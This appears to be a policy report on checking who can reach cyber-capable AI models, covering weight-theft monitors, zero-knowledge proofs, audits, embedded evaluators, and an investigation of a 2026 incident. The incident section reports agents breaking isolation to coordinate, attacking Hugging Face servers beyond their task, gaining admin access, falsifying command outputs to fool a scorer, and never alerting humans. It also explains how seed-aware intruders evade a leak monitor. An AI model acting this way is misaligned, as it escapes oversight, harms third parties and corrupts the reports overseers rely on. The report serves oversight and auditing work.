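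Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each response, it multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the response contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and by a factor below 1 if not. The researchers calibrated the factors on honest traffic so that honest operation does not raise the score on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. By a standard theorem, an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for calibration errors, the researchers put the total risk of a false alarm at no more than 1%, provided future traffic resembles the traffic they calibrated on.

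They tested the monitor on four models, the largest being Qwen3-32B. It detected every simulated intruder who did not know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seeds did much better because they could confine themselves to near-ties. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor failed to detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token throughout all 250 responses. At that rate, an intruder would need about 260 trillion tokens to steal a one-terabyte model, but only about 8,400 to steal a 256-bit encryption key.

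Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote *DiFR* and both papers on weight theft, so at least one developer has taken an interest in these methods. All the detection results come from open-weight models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained model on a prompt. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran inference correctly, using a model it had committed to, without revealing the weights. The verifier doesn't have to run the model.

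A verifier can use random checks to test a calculation without repeating it. Inference consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A times B equals C, and each grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion steps. The verifier can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and check that A times (B times r) equals C times r, which takes about three million steps. If any number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Real proof systems use more complex checks of this kind, connect them from one layer of the model to the next, and mask the numbers so that the verifier learns nothing about the weights.

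Producing a proof takes the developer much more computation than running the model. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called this overhead prohibitive, citing a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving times have fallen quickly since then. *Sable* (2026) presents a system that needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster chip. It also reports that another system, FlashProve, took 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per active parameter and token to prove a much larger mixture of experts, a type of model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. That is about the same as *Sable*'s system took on models that use all their parameters. According to Song, FlashProve's own paper reports that the proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what a normal server needs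 to read the same text. That is too much computation to prove every answer, but a developer could prove a sample for a regulator.

Other researchers have cut the cost by proving less:

- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer commit to all of the model's intermediate values and open only a few.
- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has it commit to the values between layers, then prove randomly chosen layers.
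- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers a narrower task, in which the developer proves how a committed model performs on a test chosen by an auditor.

| System | Largest model tested | Time to prove | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 0.4 seconds per token | Cost |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Proves test results, not answers to customers |
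| *Sable* | 32 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token | Does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve | A mixture of experts much larger than *Sable*'s | 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token | Proves a whole-number version of the model |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds to commit | Checks few values, and reveals some weights |
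| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion, in one run | Depends on the number of layers sampled | Can miss errors in layers it does not sample |
| Song | 0.6 billion, with a limited check at 30 billion | 450 seconds at 0.6 billion | Tolerates many errors at default settings |

Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds decimals as it goes. FlashProve and several earlier systems replace this with whole-number arithmetic because it is easier to prove. Song, an independent researcher, explains that the two versions can diverge in a long answer, and an honest developer then can't produce a proof of the answer it really sent. Song designed a system that instead checks random samples of the original floating-point arithmetic. But at its default settings, a developer could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. Reducing that limit to 10% would take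 about 6.6 times as many samples.

An auditor can make occasional proofs more effective by asking for them without warning. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer first publishes a commitment to its model. The auditor then sends questions that look like a normal customer's. As soon as it gets the answers, it reveals who it is and demands proof that the committed model produced them. The developer can't prepare a special answer because it doesn't know which customer is the auditor.

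Zero-knowledge proofs may be useful sooner for checking access than for checking answers. Checking access for the 200 organisations only requires comparing account numbers, which takes far less computation than inference. The developer could prove that every account in its committed log also appears in its committed register, without showing the regulator either one. This would suit a foreign regulator that the developer's customers don't trust with their names. The proof would not detect requests missing from the log.

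### Proof of permission

A proof of computation does not reveal the user's intent. If a penetration tester and an attacker send the same prompt, the proofs of the two answers will not show which user is the attacker.

Cryptography can, however, show that evidence of permission existed before a test began. A client could sign the scope of work with its own digital key, and the testing firm could give the developer a hash of the signed document before starting. If someone later questioned the test, the firm could reveal the document, and the developer could check that it matched the hash. A reviewer would still have to check that the client is real and owns the target.

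## What can independent auditors establish inside an AI company?

An independent auditor can check whether a developer's register of approved customers is accurate and whether everyone who used the model was on it. This requires reading the company's records, questioning its staff and trying to get past its controls, because a hash can show only that the register has not changed since, say, last month.

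### What an audit adds to a model test

Outside checks on AI companies have mostly tested models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models", and AISI's cyber ranges fit that description. Such tests measure what a model can do but reveal little about who can use it, because access depends on the company's accounts, settings and staff.

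Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but a test just before a public launch would have come too late to catch the incident.

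Models are also getting better at recognising tests. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models adjust their answers to seem less capable or more cooperative than they are. Records of what a model did in ordinary use are less prone to this problem, but outsiders can read them only if the company gives them access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because looking at one component can lead them to the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, a misuse classifier might do well in every test even though an engineer can switch it off for a customer without approval.

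### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of this table applies the levels to a trusted access programme as an illustration.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | How the auditor might check who has access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company supplies about a particular system | Read the access policy and try the model from an ordinary account |
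| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, across the whole organisation | Also pick a sample of accounts, read the evidence behind each approval and interview staff |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | Also collect records directly from the machines that control access |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Also account for every copy of the model and every route to it |

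The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and describes it as the peak of practice in January 2026. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, partly because auditors, like cryptographic checks, can miss machines that a company doesn't declare.

Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Findings about trusted access programmes could lapse quickly. An audit of OpenAI's settings from mid-November, for example, would have needed an update within weeks because the company changed its Daybreak Blue rules.

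### How much access does an auditor need?

Charnock and colleagues use a different scale, which describes the access to a model, the information about it, and the time that a company gives an evaluator. They devised it because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, so the evaluator can study the activity in its layers or train it further.

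The paper combines these into three levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, is for a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for a step change or for cases where the release decision depends on the result. Evaluators often get much less time than they would like. Apollo and AISI had under a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the longest periods in the paper's scheme exceed 20 working days.

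More access to the model isn't always the most useful thing for an auditor to request. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how audits improve with more model access, queries or computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and used its size to measure computing power.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) | What helped most |
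|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and computing power |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Model access, especially to the early layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to a first hidden layer |

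On some tasks, an auditor can therefore make up for limited access with more queries or computing power, so the auditor and the company can negotiate over this trade-off. When the lie detector was tested on types of lie that were not in its training data, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did.

The task with swapped answers is the most relevant to cyber-capable models. If an auditor sends test prompts through the developer's staff, the staff could return answers from a safer version of the model. The finding comes from small classifiers that the researchers trained, so it may not apply to a frontier model. An auditor can partly avoid the problem of swapped answers by posing as an ordinary customer, as *IMMACULATE* proposes.

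### Auditing one claim about access

If a developer claims that only vetted users can access its unrestricted cyber model, the auditor first has to establish what the claim means. "Vetted" could apply to an organisation or to each person who logs in. "Unrestricted" could mean the most permissive customer tier or the version with no safeguards. Government testers and the developer's own researchers can presumably access the model too, as perhaps can administrators at a cloud company.

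The auditor then needs two lists, one from the portal where customers apply and one from the live settings that decide whose requests get through. In a hypothetical case, the portal lists 200 approved organisations, but the live settings lift the safeguards for 206 accounts, one for each approved organisation and six more. Employees created three of the extra accounts for testing, two belong to outside evaluators, and one belongs to a customer whose approval has expired. An auditor who sampled only from the portal's list would miss all six.

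| Question | Records | People to interview | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did each approved user pass the checks? | Applications, supporting evidence, reviewers' notes, exceptions | Reviewers, and sales staff who may have wanted a quick approval | Repeat the checks for a random sample; submit a flawed application from an invented firm |
| Do the controls admit only approved users? | Live settings, active API keys, history of changes | Engineers who can change the settings | Try an ordinary account, an expired key and each cloud platform |
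| Can insiders reach the model another way? | Staff permissions, internal session logs, locations of the weights | Security staff, and researchers who use the model daily | Have an employee without permission try to get in |
| Does access end on time? | Suspensions, expired approvals, dates when customers' staff left | Account administrators at several customers | Remove a test user and time how long their key still works |
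| Would the company notice a failure? | Alerts, incident reports, tips from outside | The people who respond to alerts | Stage a break-in with a customer's consent |

Interviews can reveal where staff work around the written procedures. For example, an employee who reviews customers might explain that large customers get approval first and send their documents later. The auditor could then look for approvals that predate the paperwork.

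The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April shows why the auditor needs several kinds of evidence. If someone had borrowed a login, the portal and the live settings would still have matched, and the auditor would have had to ask the partner which of its staff were using the model. Testing the other routes to the model might have revealed a way to bypass the accounts.

This audit would need only black-box access to the model, through each type of account, but comprehensive information about the company. None of Charnock and colleagues' three levels quite fits, because they pair deep information with deep model access. An auditor who asked for AL3 would get the weights, which are among the company's most sensitive assets, but might not get the approval files.

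After a clean audit, the auditor could report only that, on a given date, the live settings matched the approvals and the tests found no other way in. That would be much stronger evidence than the developer's own word, but it would not show that the approved users were honest.

### Keeping the audit secure

An auditor who tests the most permissive tier gains access to the model, so the register should include the auditor's account. Someone who stole the auditor's login could misuse the model.

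Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report, map these dangers in a matrix. It sets six types of evaluator access, from sending prompts to entering the computing infrastructure, against seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
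- accidental exposure of information
- compromise of the evaluator's credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

Each combination gets an indicative severity rating. The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they reflect judgement rather than a count of past incidents. Google supported the project and staff from frontier AI companies took part, which probably makes the framework more acceptable to developers. An evaluator might weigh the risks of too little access more heavily.

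Theft of the model is less of a concern in an audit of customer access, because the auditor never needs the weights. The greater concern is accidental exposure of the approval files, which name the customers and may describe what they are testing. Hurel and colleagues divide the remedies into technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Charnock and colleagues give examples from other industries, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and a log of every file the auditor opens.

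### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on how to make such arrangements credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

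- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Evaluators keep full editorial control.
- **Different viewpoints.** Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose disagreements.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only on narrow grounds and for a limited time, and must let evaluators speak freely to the board.
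- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need safeguards against hostile lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own highly privileged staff would see when doing comparable work, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November and said they would also support its commitments under the White House accord on AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

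| Assessor | What it will examine | Length or extent | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and later the monitors themselves | At first, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards success) | Findings, after redaction |
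| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Continuing collaboration | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The assessors can see much that outsiders normally can't. Apollo will be able to query unfinished versions of models and examine training data, code and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff will be able to read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

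However, OpenAI keeps considerable control over the auditors' access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

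Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a weekend, for example, Apollo might confirm it from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but an important fact may never reach the public if it exists only in people's memories.

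OpenAI can also ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but they may tell readers how the redactions affected their findings. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, but it will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take disputes to the same committee.

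Apollo's November terms, which rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics said the agreements gave much narrower access than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, via Boise State Public Radio).

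Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI having the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, and to each assessor having different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but some of the article's evidence comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

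OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The reply about standards is only partly convincing. The Evaluator Forum had already published its conditions, and its earlier AEF-1 standard sets minimum terms for outside evaluations in general. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its own conditions. But the Forum says that embedded evaluation needs far more work on standards.

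The critics are right about the promise itself, since Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Whether this damages the work depends on what is being audited. Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of alignment tests without reading Slack. But an auditor investigating who got access to a cyber-capable model would miss a great deal without Slack access, such as a manager's message asking a colleague to approve an important customer quickly.

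### What Anthropic and Google have done

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems.

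METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

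In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders would not otherwise have known about this disagreement. Anthropic let METR publish it, which is good evidence that an invited assessor can contradict its host.

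Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show others how to go faster. He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had pledged in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Redactions might do less harm in an audit of customer access. METR's conclusion depended on figures that Anthropic considered commercially valuable. But an access auditor could report how many accounts it checked, how many lacked a valid approval and how quickly the company closed those, without naming a customer or revealing how the model works.

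A developer who sees an evaluator's questions can prepare its model for them. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to solve this problem, a pilot apparently run with Brundage's auditing institute AVERI, in which Google cannot see the test prompts. Google's researchers expect hiding the prompts to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments. A cyber test might reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed, which the evaluator has good reason to hide from the developer too.

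### Does anyone audit customer access?

None of the four scopes OpenAI announced covers customer access or misuse by cyber customers. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. METR's project at Anthropic was about the pace of research. These subjects are important after the Hugging Face incident, but a favourable report on any of them would not be evidence that only vetted users can reach a cyber-capable model.

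The Evaluator Forum's conditions would not guarantee such an audit either, because they allow a company to withhold customers' sensitive data, which could include the approval files and session logs that the auditor needs. Customers have a strong claim to that protection. For most checks, the company could show the auditor account numbers instead of names. The auditor could then open full files only for a small sample of customers who had agreed to this when they joined the programme.

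### How independent are the auditors?

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. This removes an obvious reason to please the company, but Transluce needs other funding to pay its staff. Brundage and colleagues consider new payment models urgent, because an auditor that depends on fees from its clients may hesitate to offend them.

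Goodfire is less clearly an independent auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work may still do more to help OpenAI fix problems than to help outsiders check OpenAI's claims.

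OpenAI chose all four organisations, and it must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. The risks in RUSI's matrix make it reasonable to screen people for security and conflicts of interest, but a company could also use its veto to keep out a persistent critic. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an official body to oversee auditors.

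Cooling-off periods would be awkward in such a small field. The Frontier Model Forum calls the market for outside assessment "relatively nascent", and the same names recur. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI this year, and Apollo Research had already carried out several studies with OpenAI. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. Apollo sees an advantage in outside specialists who can spread scarce expertise across several developers. Charnock and colleagues point out that these specialists could also accidentally carry one company's secrets to another.

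This shortage should be less of an obstacle to auditing customer access. Few people know how to investigate whether a model is deceiving its developers, but banks' auditors routinely check customer files, and many security firms test access controls. A team drawn from both groups could do most of the work, and a specialist in AI models could confirm which safeguards the company removes for each type of account.

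Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

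The dismissals could make colleagues more cautious, although they alone do not prove retaliation, since the three employees' public criticism came after they lost their jobs, according to NPR. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could not tell Apollo in confidence that a colleague had approved a customer without the proper checks. The Evaluator Forum's protections against retaliation cover the evaluators, so employees would need separate protection and a way to contact the auditor without their employer finding out.

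## What did outside investigators learn from the 2026 incidents?

An investigator has to reconstruct an incident from whatever records survive, unlike an auditor, who examines a company's controls while they are supposed to be working. The best-documented attempt to reconstruct an incident involving a cyber-capable model followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during an internal evaluation, with no outside customer using the model. OpenAI took nine days to realise its agents were responsible, counting from when they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

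### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and said a combination of signals had exposed the intruder. It cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, reported the break-in to the police, and published a disclosure on 16 July. By then it knew that a system of AI agents had run the attack, but not which model the agents used.

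The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes what followed:

1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software, and began shutting the test down. They had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.
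2. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them.
3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Its own evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.
4. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

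In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls the exchange about the credentials his favourite detail. The exchange also shows why attribution was hard. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but not who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' logs but had not connected them with the news. The companies needed to compare records, and did so only because OpenAI's staff had found the credentials and asked about them.

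Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the intruder took from 9 to 13 July. The records came from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, a machine for running programs in isolation, according to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A more careful attacker might have deleted those logs.

### The earlier warnings

OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs, or saw them and failed to act. The signs involved Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents could reach. By 12 May, agents had started leaving each other messages there. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory this way, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

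On 27 June, an alert led responders to the message board and to the ExploitGym run behind it, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

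OpenAI's staff therefore had evidence of the problem on three occasions before the breach. The greater weakness was in how people responded to the alerts, and an auditor who checked only whether the alerts worked might have missed it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, and the outside investigators did not test it.

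### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the two days originally planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

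OpenAI set the period for the investigators to study as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the models reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The scope left out the agents' earlier behaviour in training, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the damage, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigators therefore could not check OpenAI's account of most of the missed warnings.

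The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board that the agents set up on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model that had led the attack.

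Anyone who gets records from a company needs to know what is missing. The investigators could check this because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. For the first test, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

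OpenAI had earlier chosen to go ahead without a fuller set of transcripts because assembling one would take substantial time. After these results, it provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. They then linked 99 of 100 messages in a new sample to agents in their set. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of finding at most one unlinked message in the sample would have been only about 4%. A report based on the first set would have missed most of the attack, and readers would have had no way to tell.

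However, both records came from OpenAI, and the test could not detect agents that never used the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the rest. They say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editorial decisions, but they stand by their findings.

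### What they found

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

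Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

The investigators also found that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified the record of what its command did. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. All the cases found were small, obvious experiments, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but seemed to print "SPOOFTEST". However, the investigators point out that successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

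A tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem, because the output was already false when it entered the record. A developer would need to compare the log with a second record, such as a network traffic log, from a machine the agent could not control.

### Using an AI model to read the evidence

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them all. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They checked what they could by hand, but the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to trust it.

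Some of this analysis was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified outputs. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The agent that summarised this did not make clear that the submission was deceptive, and a second agent, asked to review the summary, suggested that the summary made it sound too worrying.

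GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as later saying that the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Without AI, three people could not have mapped the activity of 1,200 agents in six days, and Hugging Face's own AI analysis had helped it respond quickly. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that using AI to counter rogue AI "came up short" in a real-world test. The case is better evidence that investigators need to measure how often their tools fail. They could insert a few invented incidents into the transcripts and count how many the model finds. Using a model from another developer would also avoid relying on one that may be implicated in the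 incidents.

### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI's 37-page report and the investigators' 91-page report came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so neither report responds to the other. The two reports agree on the main events and on which model led the attack. OpenAI's report also covers the damage, which was outside the investigators' scope. OpenAI says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face can check these figures against its own systems. OpenAI also says that CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

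The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

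The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better. Many of the agents were confident that their task was impossible, and if so, there was no solution to steal. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions, but the investigators could read their reasoning.

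The disagreement about tampering is more serious because OpenAI plans to rely more on automated monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The investigators say OpenAI gave them transcripts in which agents had altered outputs. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Someone with access to both logs could settle the question by comparing them for the 96 transcripts.

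The investigators also did not try to explain how the behaviour arose in training. The only explanation outsiders have so far comes from OpenAI, which says that its training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for cheating. METR had recommended that independent investigators examine such causes, a process that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

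### How other incidents became known

Hugging Face disclosed the attack within a week, but other cases took longer to come out. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations dating back to April.

The Australian government waited even longer to learn that an agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed the portal on 18 June, and the government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

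| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure | Who checked, or could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
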